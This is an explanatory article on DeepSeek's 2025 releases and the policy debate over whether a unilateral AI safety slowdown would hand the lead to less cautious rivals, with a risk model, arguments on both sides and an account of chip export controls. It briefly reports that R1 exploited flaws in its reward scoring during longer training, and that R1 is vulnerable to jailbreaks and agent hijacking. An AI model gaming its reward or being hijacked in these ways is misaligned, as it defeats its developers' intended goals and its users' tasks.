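# DeepSeek's 2025 releases as a test of fears about less cautious rivals

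## DeepSeek's 2025 releases and the fear about less cautious rivals

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models of the time at a much lower price. DeepSeek released it with open weights, publishing the model's learned numbers for download so that anyone with the hardware could run or alter it. R1's safeguards, the training, filters and release rules meant to stop a model from causing harm, were weaker than those of its American competitors.

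Many people took the release as evidence on an older worry about unilateral slowdowns, in which one company or country slows its AI development for safety without a matching commitment from others. A less cautious rival, one that would build or release powerful AI with weaker safety measures, may then take the lead, and the world may end up in more danger than if nobody had slowed down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this worry to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It also cites a mathematical model of such a race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, before DeepSeek existed.

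### The company and its releases

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to predict market movements. According to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025), he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. This was before the United States imposed export controls on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

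High-Flyer owned and funded DeepSeek through 2025. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated interview with Liang, describes a company with no plans to raise money and a commitment to open-source all its models. But Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, later reported a first outside funding round of about 50 billion yuan, including roughly 20 billion from Liang himself, at a valuation of about $59 billion. After a second, larger round, Liang still held about 67% of the company, directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), so he has kept control throughout. His stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities. He calls it the company's "main quest" in leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examines.

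The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* and from the short news notices that DeepSeek posts with its models.

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | General-purpose chat model, later the starting point for R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Reasoning model with open weights |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Update of V3, better at mathematics and code |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Update of R1; score on a 2025 mathematics contest up from 70.0% to 87.5% |
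| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | A single model with a reasoning mode and a quick-answer mode |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English, better at coding and search tasks |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Experimental design that makes long texts cheaper to process; prices cut by more than half |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Reasoning while using tools; Speciale concentrated on hard reasoning |
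| 24 April 2026 | V4 (preview) | New generation in two sizes, able to take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once |

DeepSeek built all its 2025 models by retraining and extending one base model, V3. It did not release a new generation until sixteen months after V3.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the learned numbers), of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek first trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English. After that stage, a model can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to answer questions well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek turned this raw version, V3-Base, into a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

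They began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, and a simple loop:

1. Pick a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its final answer after.
3. Score every attempt by rule. A mathematics answer must match the known result and a program must pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that keep to the required format.
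4. Compare each attempt with the other 15. Its "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a score of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. To keep training stable, the method caps how far one update can shift the model's choices and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. Unlike the more common alternative, it doesn't need a second large network to estimate how well an attempt is going, which saves memory and computation.

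No reward depended on the content of the reasoning, and no human wrote examples of it. Over training, R1-Zero nevertheless began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer among several attempts.

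R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and switched between languages. The team therefore trained R1 first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that included an extra reward for staying in one language. Next they had the model produce many answers, kept the good ones, and trained it on those together with material on writing and other general tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward came from a separate model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The team used general material with these rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on such rewards led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

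So DeepSeek did train R1 for safety, though late and briefly. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest, hardly better than R1-Zero, while its scores for following instructions and pleasing users rose greatly. Its ability to reason came mostly from the simple loop, which DeepSeek had now described in print. Any group with a strong base model, enough chips and a stock of checkable questions could try it.

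### What the licence allows

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence that lets anyone use, copy, change, redistribute and sell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice. In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and expressly allowed them to train other models on R1's output. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models, which need far less hardware than the original, and published them. It did not publish its training data.

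A developer that offers a model only through its own website or programming interface can correct a mistake after release by blocking a user, patching a weakness or withdrawing the model. DeepSeek can do this on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and those copies do not include the safety filters that run on its servers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, and that further training by a third party can undo the protections inside a public model.

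### The week of 27 January 2025

The public reaction came a week after R1's release and a month after V3's. DeepSeek's app had been out since 10 January, and on 27 January it passed ChatGPT to become the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. The phrase refers to 1957, when the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did.

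On the same Monday, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, fell by 17%, erasing close to $600 billion of market value. NBC DFW called it the biggest drop ever for a US company. The selling spread to firms that supply or power data centres. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that by mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom was down more than 19% and the electricity producer Constellation Energy was down 20%. President Donald Trump said that day that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

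Investors were reacting mainly to cost. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for under $6 million, and if good models were that cheap, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities whom McKenna quotes, disagreed. He thought that no major American company would build on DeepSeek, and he treated the fall as a chance to buy. A share price is also poor evidence about safety. The fall shows that many investors now believed Chinese developers were closer behind, or that competing with the leaders cost less, than they had thought. It doesn't show whether a careful developer can slow down without falling too far behind, and the Sputnik label conflated these two issues.

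### The fear as a calculation

The fear becomes easier to judge once its parts have separate names. Picture a careful leader and a less cautious rival, both working towards AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and suppose that the danger depends on who finishes first. Then let

- a be the risk of catastrophe if the leader finishes first at full speed;
- b be the lower risk if the leader slows down and still finishes first;
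- r be the risk if the rival finishes first;
- q0 be the rival's chance of finishing first when the leader does not slow down;
- q1 be the rival's chance of finishing first when the leader does.

Slowing down lowers the total risk when

(1 − q1) × b + q1 × r < (1 − q0) × a + q0 × r.

The left side is the total risk with the slowdown and the right side the total risk without it. Rearranging gives a break-even value for q1, the highest chance of losing the lead that the leader can accept before the slowdown does more harm than good:

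break-even q1 = q0 + (1 − q0) × (a − b) / (r − b).

This holds as long as r is greater than b. The fraction compares the gain from caution, a − b, with the loss to a leader that has slowed down and is overtaken, r − b.

The following numbers are for illustration only and are not estimates. If a is 10%, b is 6%, r is 20% and q0 is 10%, the total risk at full speed is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. The slowdown lowers that risk as long as q1 stays below about 36%, so the rival's chance of winning could more than triple and the slowdown would still be safer. If r is 40% instead, the break-even value of q1 falls to about 21%. If r is 10%, the slowdown lowers the risk for any q1 below 100%.

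That last result holds because, when r equals a, the rival is exactly as dangerous as the leader would be at full speed. Losing the race is then no worse than rushing to win it, and every case in which the careful leader still wins is a gain. The fear is therefore justified only if the rival is more dangerous than the leader would be in a hurry, not just less careful than a leader taking its time.

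How much a slowdown raises q1 depends on how the rival makes progress. A rival that learns from the leader gains less from the leader's pause than one might expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to learn. If u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, the follower takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u times the original lead to catch up. At u = 3.9 the multiple is about two, so a six-month lead lasts about a year. A leader that moves more slowly than the follower's own research will eventually lose its lead, unless it finishes first.

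In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause. But if the follower is racing, a domestic rule that caps risk month by month has the feared effect of raising the worldwide probability, even though it lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. The rule slows development late, when systems are already very capable and the follower can catch up, so the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length. Gan's figures are illustrative, however. The six-month lead and the one-year catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model assumes that whoever finishes first ends the danger from both sides.

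### Why a slowdown that looks good on average can still lose

Nobody knows q1 or r, and people who agree on their averages can still disagree about what to do. In this example, a stays at 10%, b at 6% and q0 at 10%. A slowdown either leaves the rival's chance of winning (q1) at 10% or raises it to 40%, r is either 10% or 40%, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| q1 | r | Total risk at full speed | Total risk with a slowdown |
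|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 10% | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 13.0% | 19.6% |
| Average | | 11.5% | 10.8% |

The slowdown is better in three of the four cases and on average. But someone who plans for the least favourable plausible values will choose full speed, because in the row where both values are high, the figure is 19.6% with the slowdown and 13% without it. A planner may reasonably give extra weight to the worst case when the harm is irreversible and the probabilities are guesses.

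This argument is weak because the planner above applied the pessimism only to the rival, although the leader's own risk is just as uncertain. If a is 30% and b is 18%, and we keep the pessimistic values for the rival, with q1 and r both at 40%, full speed carries a total risk of 31% and the slowdown about 27%. The same worst-case rule now favours slowing down. Its result depends on which dangers the planner allows to be large, and planners are likely to be more pessimistic about a vivid foreign competitor than about their own laboratory.

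### What DeepSeek could show

DeepSeek's record bears on q1 through its distance from the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. This distance is usually measured by the capability gap, which is the time, generally in months, between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model of equal ability. If the gap is short, the leader could lose its place after even a modest slowdown. Companies also hold unreleased models, so comparing public models can misstate the real lead. How a rival closes the gap also matters. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say they did not add such material on purpose. A follower that draws on the leader's output in this way fits Gan's picture of diffusion, and would itself slow down somewhat if the leader did.

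Evidence on r comes from how careless the company is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models for vulnerability to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that it abandons its user's task. This evidence is indirect, because r concerns a future system capable of catastrophe and the tested models were not capable of it. A company may or may not grow more careful as its models become more dangerous. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors, though people seldom discuss their product's dangers at a funding meeting.

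The formula also treats q0, q1 and r as fixed numbers, when in practice each side watches the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, going at full speed pushes up q0, and the risk on the right-hand side of the inequality is higher than it looks. In other models, the follower races whatever the leader does. One of these, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), has two competing firms. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can support, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Holding back therefore doesn't change the follower's behavior, and how much the leader loses by it depends only on the size of the lead.

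American companies have the same problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, and a belief that no single lab "can afford to pull the brake alone". Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result for three competing labs: one lab's restraint does not slow the race, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up. A Chinese rival is therefore only one obstacle to an American developer slowing down alone. The behaviour of DeepSeek and its American competitors after January 2025 can help show which of these accounts is more accurate.

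### Two harms outside the formula

A rival that stays a year behind the leader can still do damage if it publishes everything it makes. Criminals and hostile groups then get capable models with removable safeguards, only later than they would have from a reckless leader. This harm belongs in any overall judgment of DeepSeek, but it is a weaker argument against slowing down than people often suppose. If the rival would publish the same models on the same dates whether or not the leader slowed down, the harm doesn't affect the choice. It counts against a slowdown only if the slowdown makes it worse, for instance by delaying defences that the leader would have built. It could even count in favour of a slowdown if the rival depends on the leader's ideas and would have less to publish without them.

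The formula also leaves out a political harm. Many Americans who oppose a slowdown worry less about an accident at a Chinese lab than about what the Chinese state would do with the strongest AI in the world. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models and a competitor of DeepSeek, holds that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment", because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern the technology. Adding a penalty to r accounts for this harm. In the illustrative example, a person who thinks an authoritarian lead is as bad as an extra 20 percentage points of catastrophe risk would use 40% for r instead of 20%, which lowers the break-even value of q1 from about 36% to about 21%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about DeepSeek's models and still disagree about slowing down, because they differ on how much it matters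 who leads.

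## Whether DeepSeek ruled out slowing down: the two sides

The argument over what R1 meant for AI safety began on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*, called the release "a kind of Rorschach test". People who wanted the United States to be the first to build AGI took it as a warning to move faster. Safety researchers had long feared that talk of a race would make AI development reckless, and saw that fear coming true. Both groups accepted roughly the same facts about R1 but disagreed about what the United States should do next.

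### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had noticed the political force of China well before R1. In 2023 he said that he could have two conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington that "go very differently" depending on whether China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). R1 supplied a concrete example. Four days after the market fall, his colleague Alex Rampell set out the firm's view in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). Rampell wrote that the Biden administration had wanted to limit AI development but "ended up just limiting America's lead". He thought America needed open innovation and "low regulatory burdens" to win.

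David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, drew the same lesson. He posted that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reproduces the post.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued against slowing down at a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek on 8 April 2025. In his written testimony, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025), he said he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry about a Chinese surprise. He thought trade restrictions could not contain Chinese AI, so America "must race ahead". He also had no faith in safety treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons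 Convention of 1972 and then secretly built biological weapons on a massive scale, and Thierer expected China to treat promises about AI the same way. His proposals to Congress included open-source AI, more energy, more foreign engineers, and a federal law to override or freeze almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals.

Vice President JD Vance had taken a similar line on 11 February, at an international AI summit in Paris. In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he says he has come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warns that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The Washington Times (2025) highlighted his line that "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (The Daily Signal, 2025), Hodges recorded Vance's concession that this didn't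 mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", and pointed out that he attacked Beijing without naming China. Vance spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, linked DeepSeek most directly to a policy request. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It judged R1 "at best on par with several US models" but took the release as proof that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and complained that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft. It argued that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than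 Chinese ones, so China gains from each new law. OpenAI therefore asked for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. In exchange, companies would voluntarily share information with the federal government and cooperate on testing.

Together these statements amount to an argument with three premises:

1. The rival is close. America has little time to spare.
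2. The rival is careless or hostile. Its government is authoritarian, and its models give harmful help more readily.
3. Safety rules cost speed, and American rules slow mainly American companies.
4. Therefore American safety rules raise the total risk, because they make it likelier that the more dangerous developer wins.

In the break-even formula, the second premise makes r high, and the other two make q1 climb steeply when the leader slows down. But none of these speakers states the whole argument. Thierer and Vance care mostly about power, prosperity and censorship, and by losing to China they mean losing influence. The safety version came later, from a more cautious source, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. He wrote that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". By alignment risks he means the danger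 that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

The argument gained support in Washington. By August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, were celebrating a move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race", which they attributed partly to China's rapid progress. Andreessen was still making the case in February 2026, when he said in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) that the world would end up running on either American or Chinese AI, though he also thought that freely available models might win and leave neither country in charge.

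### The case for restraint

Newton worried that the more people saw AI as an existential contest with China, "the less safely it will be built", as he put it in Platformer. He also criticized DeepSeek, which he said "has not said one word about AI safety". That was a little harsh, since DeepSeek had given R1 some brief safety training, but he was thinking of plans for controlling much more powerful systems. American companies had at least tried to draw up such plans. Newton expected some people to treat DeepSeek's silence as a reason for American companies to drop their own safety efforts. He thought this would be a mistake because no company, American or Chinese, knew how to make a superhuman system share human values, so one that an American company rushed to build first would still be dangerous.

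On 31 January, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that some people would seize on DeepSeek as a "rationale for eliminating domestic oversight" (Wheeler, 2025). OpenAI's submission six weeks later fits the prediction fairly well, although OpenAI wanted to replace state rules with a voluntary federal scheme rather than simply remove them.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the most complete argument. He grants that the United States and China are competing and that national security is what counts, but asks whether deregulation makes a country more secure. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any danger oversight would remove, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri says this makes sense only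 if three assumptions all hold.

The case for giving up safety to stay ahead requires a lead that lasts. Abiri doubts that one can, and DeepSeek is one of his main examples. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. It fell even though America had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads through published research, leaks and people who change jobs, and the cost of matching an existing model keeps falling. Abiri argues that a country that gives up safety for such a lead accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

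The fear of losing to less cautious rivals also assumes that rules slow developers down by enough to matter. Abiri thinks good rules need not do so, and he draws most of his evidence from other industries. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that gave the regulator fixed deadlines. He admits that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest.

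Lastly, finishing first must add more security than rushing takes away. In the near term, Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation on a scale only machines can manage. In the medium term, he expects AI to help small groups make biological weapons, a danger that makes him especially worried about open weights. In the long term, he fears AGI that no state can control. Testing requirements, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and liability laws would reduce these dangers, but deregulation removes these safeguards. If both countries race on this reasoning, each makes the other less secure, which is why his title refers to "mutually assured deregulation."

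Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, replied to Amodei in September 2026. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the race is for: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing an attack that the other side's systems can't detect or repair. He doesn't count a higher place on a leaderboard. He also sees a contradiction in the usual warning about China, because the people who fear that AI will escape human control tend to assume that it would faithfully obey the Chinese government. And he thinks a very large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders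 might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

### Where the two cases part

Both sides rely on the same observation, that Chinese models had come close. Thierer concludes that America must not lose even a month, while Abiri concludes that no lead is worth sacrificing safety for. They differ in what they expect at the end of the race. If the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months is enough, provided it comes at the right moment. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. If there is no such moment, and capabilities keep spreading as they did between 2023 and 2025, falling behind for a few months does little harm.

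Abiri's point about lasting leads works better against the fear of Chinese domination than against the fear of an accident. Domination takes time, so it requires a lasting lead. A careless developer could cause a catastrophe soon after it builds a dangerous system, even if its lead would not have lasted. To answer that fear, Abiri needs his other claims, that rules slow development only a little and that rushing makes the leader dangerous too.

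Newton's argument also has a gap. He shows why believing in a race is harmful, but the belief could still be true. If China would build dangerous AI first, Americans would be in a race even if they stopped talking about one. The harm he describes is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting the belief, and for even those who accept it to continue safety work.

### Who profits from the race

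Newton wrote that venture capitalists love to describe AI as a contest with China because doing so helps them argue against regulation, which would slow their returns, and helps sell military technology, in which they also invest. Abiri argues more broadly that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want simple stories.

The people in question are open about their interests. Andreessen told his audience in 2026 that his firm was "enthusiastically funding" AI start-ups. OpenAI's position had also shifted in a way that suited the company. Fortune (2025) noted that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had asked for AI regulation many times before the company sought protection from state bills. In the submission seeking that protection, OpenAI also used competition with China to argue that American companies should be free to train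 on copyrighted works, which has great commercial value to OpenAI but no obvious connection to safety.

The investors could be right even though they have a stake in the outcome. Newton acknowledged that their story "builds on a rational fear" that an authoritarian government might build superhuman AI first and use it against democracies. People on the other side have ties too. Newton told his readers that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check the claims in this dispute, and several are easy enough to check.

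OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" is poorly supported. Liang has kept control of the company, and Andreessen, who shares OpenAI's worry about China, said on The a16z Show that DeepSeek had surprised China too and had not been picked as a national champion. OpenAI also warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. That concern is fair for DeepSeek's own service and for future releases, which could contain hidden flaws, but DeepSeek cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded. The complaint about harmful instructions is stronger, and outsiders can test it by giving Chinese and American models the same requests.

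### Whether any rule had slowed an American developer

The argument that R1 proved American restraint hands China the lead depends on there having been some American restraint. The main candidate is the order that Sacks and Rampell blamed, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It did not limit computing power or bar open-source models, although Rampell described it as an attempt to do both. The computing threshold he objected to determined who had to report, and the order asked only for a study of open weights. Thierer, who wanted much the same policies as Rampell, wrote that the Biden administration "generally supported open-source AI". Newton called the order's restrictions "gentle". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

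Little other AI safety regulation was in force. Witnesses at the April hearing lamented the lack of a federal AI framework, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025). The European Union had passed its AI Act, but its duties for makers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. In its request for relief from state rules on frontier models, OpenAI named only one safety bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024. Thierer's complaint was mostly about bills that had not passed, and a count of AI-related bills is a poor measure of safety regulation, since it covers every kind of AI proposal and most bills fail. Vance credited America's success to its "open regulatory environment", according to Roll Call.

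American companies tested their models before release under their own policies, which took some time, but no binding safety rule had slowed them much. DeepSeek came close to competitors that were already moving about as fast as they could. R1 is therefore evidence about the size of the lead when the leader is moving at near full speed, and it can't show what happens when the leader slows down.

The acceleration side can fairly reply that its worry was about the future. If the lead was short even without rules, there was little room for rules that would shorten it further. How much a rule shortens the lead depends on its type, which neither side discusses enough. As an illustration, assume that a leader is six months ahead and that both developers would otherwise advance at the same pace. A rule that holds each finished model for one month of testing, while work on the next one continues,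 cuts the lead to five months, where it stays. A rule that slows all the leader's development by 10% shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year, so it disappears after five years. If the slowdown is 50%, the lead disappears after one year. A leader with a fairly close rival could stay ahead under the first rule but not the last, yet people argue about whether the lead is long enough to allow "regulation" without distinguishing between these rules.

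Abiri's evidence doesn't settle how much regulation would slow AI companies. The British sandbox was faster than the regulator's ordinary approval process, and American drug reviews became faster over time. Both cases show that a well-run regulator delays companies less than a badly run one, but not that companies under a good regulator move as fast as unregulated ones, which is the comparison that matters in a race.

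### What a model built under export controls can show

DeepSeek built R1 under American export controls, which are meant to slow China, the follower. Safety rules would instead slow the leader in order to make it more careful. DeepSeek's success might show that the controls failed, or that they had not yet had time to work, but it is not direct evidence of how a testing requirement would affect OpenAI.

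DeepSeek's success matters indirectly in two ways. If export controls can't hold China back, America has one less means of protecting its lead during a slowdown, so slowing down becomes riskier. This is the sound part of Thierer's argument, and it explains why he moves straight from the failure of containment to the need for speed. But the usual explanation for DeepSeek's success also weakens the case for acceleration. Abiri says that a shortage of chips pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Andreessen likes to quote an old investor's rule that more start-ups die of indigestion than of starvation, because scarcity makes people inventive. Someone who believes that a serious shortage of chips made DeepSeek better should hesitate to claim that a few weeks of safety testing would ruin the richest AI companies in the world. The comparison is loose, because writing more efficient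 code helps a company get round a shortage of chips but not a waiting period.

### A rival that ignores the example

The hardest problem for the restraint side is a competitor that does not slow down. Abiri's first answer is that China regulates its own companies. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and registration for AI services offered to the public, and he reports that this delayed ERNIE Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, by about six months. Chinese competitors are therefore not lawless, but he also writes that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard, and that China relaxed an earlier draft of the rules to help its industry. The rules also require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a government that checks a chatbot for political loyalty is not necessarily checking whether it could help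 make a weapon or escape control.

Abiri's second answer is cooperation, and he holds that the biological risks in particular need coordinated action between countries. Yet his account of international agreements is bleak. By his count, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the best-known joint statement on AI safety, contains one binding commitment, which is to meet again. Thierer's example of Soviet cheating is a serious but limited warning. The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, so the example shows only that a treaty without verification can fail badly. It is unclear whether anyone could verify a treaty on AI, and Abiri himself says that work on AGI inside commercial data centres would be extremely hard to monitor.

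America could slow down modestly without China's consent, as long as it slowed by less than its lead. Amodei proposes this in the essay that Bauschard criticises, arguing that democracies may slow their development by no more than the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard accepts that America must roughly keep pace with China. Both men reject stopping altogether and racing regardless of the consequences. They still disagree about how large and how useful the American lead is.

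The margin may also be less fragile than it looks if the rival relies on copying. Newton observed that American labs had invented the techniques DeepSeek built on. He thought Chinese developers would probably wait for an American company to release a good AI agent and then imitate it, much like the follower in Gan's model.

A rival that won't stop is a problem for the acceleration side too, because going faster doesn't stop it either. Platformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". If Chinese developers can reproduce each American advance within months and then publish it, American speed brings forward the date when everybody has the same capability. Racing reduces the danger only if the leader uses its months in front for something useful, such as building defences or learning how to control the next system. Such work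 is the best reason for wanting the lead, so the case for speed is weaker if it leaves no time for it.

### The facts on which the two sides depend

Much of this dispute depends on facts that people can investigate. The behaviour of DeepSeek and its American competitors after January 2025 is relevant to every question below except the last, which depends on how much power the first sufficiently advanced system would give its owner.

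| Question | Answer that favours going faster | Answer that favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind was DeepSeek? | A few months, and gaining | Far enough for the leader to spend some time on safety |
| How did it keep up? | Mostly by its own research, which an American pause would not slow | Mostly by learning from American models and methods |
| Do export controls hold it back? | Hardly at all, so America can only outrun it | Enough to protect the lead during a slowdown |
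| How weak are its safeguards? | Much weaker than those of an American developer in a hurry | About as weak as those of an American developer in a hurry |
| Does it become more careful as its models improve? | No, and Beijing does not make it | Yes, by choice or under pressure from Beijing |
| How much time do safety rules cost? | Enough to lose the lead | Weeks for each model, with little effect on the pace of research |
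| What does a close rival do to American developers? | They speed up and keep their safety standards | They speed up by cutting safety work |
| Does finishing first bring a lasting advantage? | Yes, even with a lead of a few months | No, because others soon have the same systems |

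## Whether chip export controls failed or bought time

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on American chips while the United States was trying to keep its best chips out of China. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, or had even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become efficient. Others thought the controls had come late and had many gaps, and took R1 as a reason to tighten them. The dispute matters for unilateral slowdowns because a leader that can hold its rival back has more time to work on safety.

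### The chips at issue

Training a model depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate and exchange data with each other. Running a finished model depends more on how fast each chip reads its own memory, especially for a reasoning model, which produces a lot of text. Nvidia designed some of its chips to fall just within American export limits. The comparison below of the H100, H800 and H20 comes from *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND.

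| Nvidia chip | Main feature | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Strong at both training and running models | Banned since its release |
| H800 | Matches the H100's computing performance, but with slower links to other chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Computing performance 6.7 times worse than the H100's, but fast memory | Legal until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Banned until January 2026, then allowed by individual licence |
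| B200, GB200 | Newer "Blackwell" generation; the four above are "Hopper" chips | Licence required, none reported |

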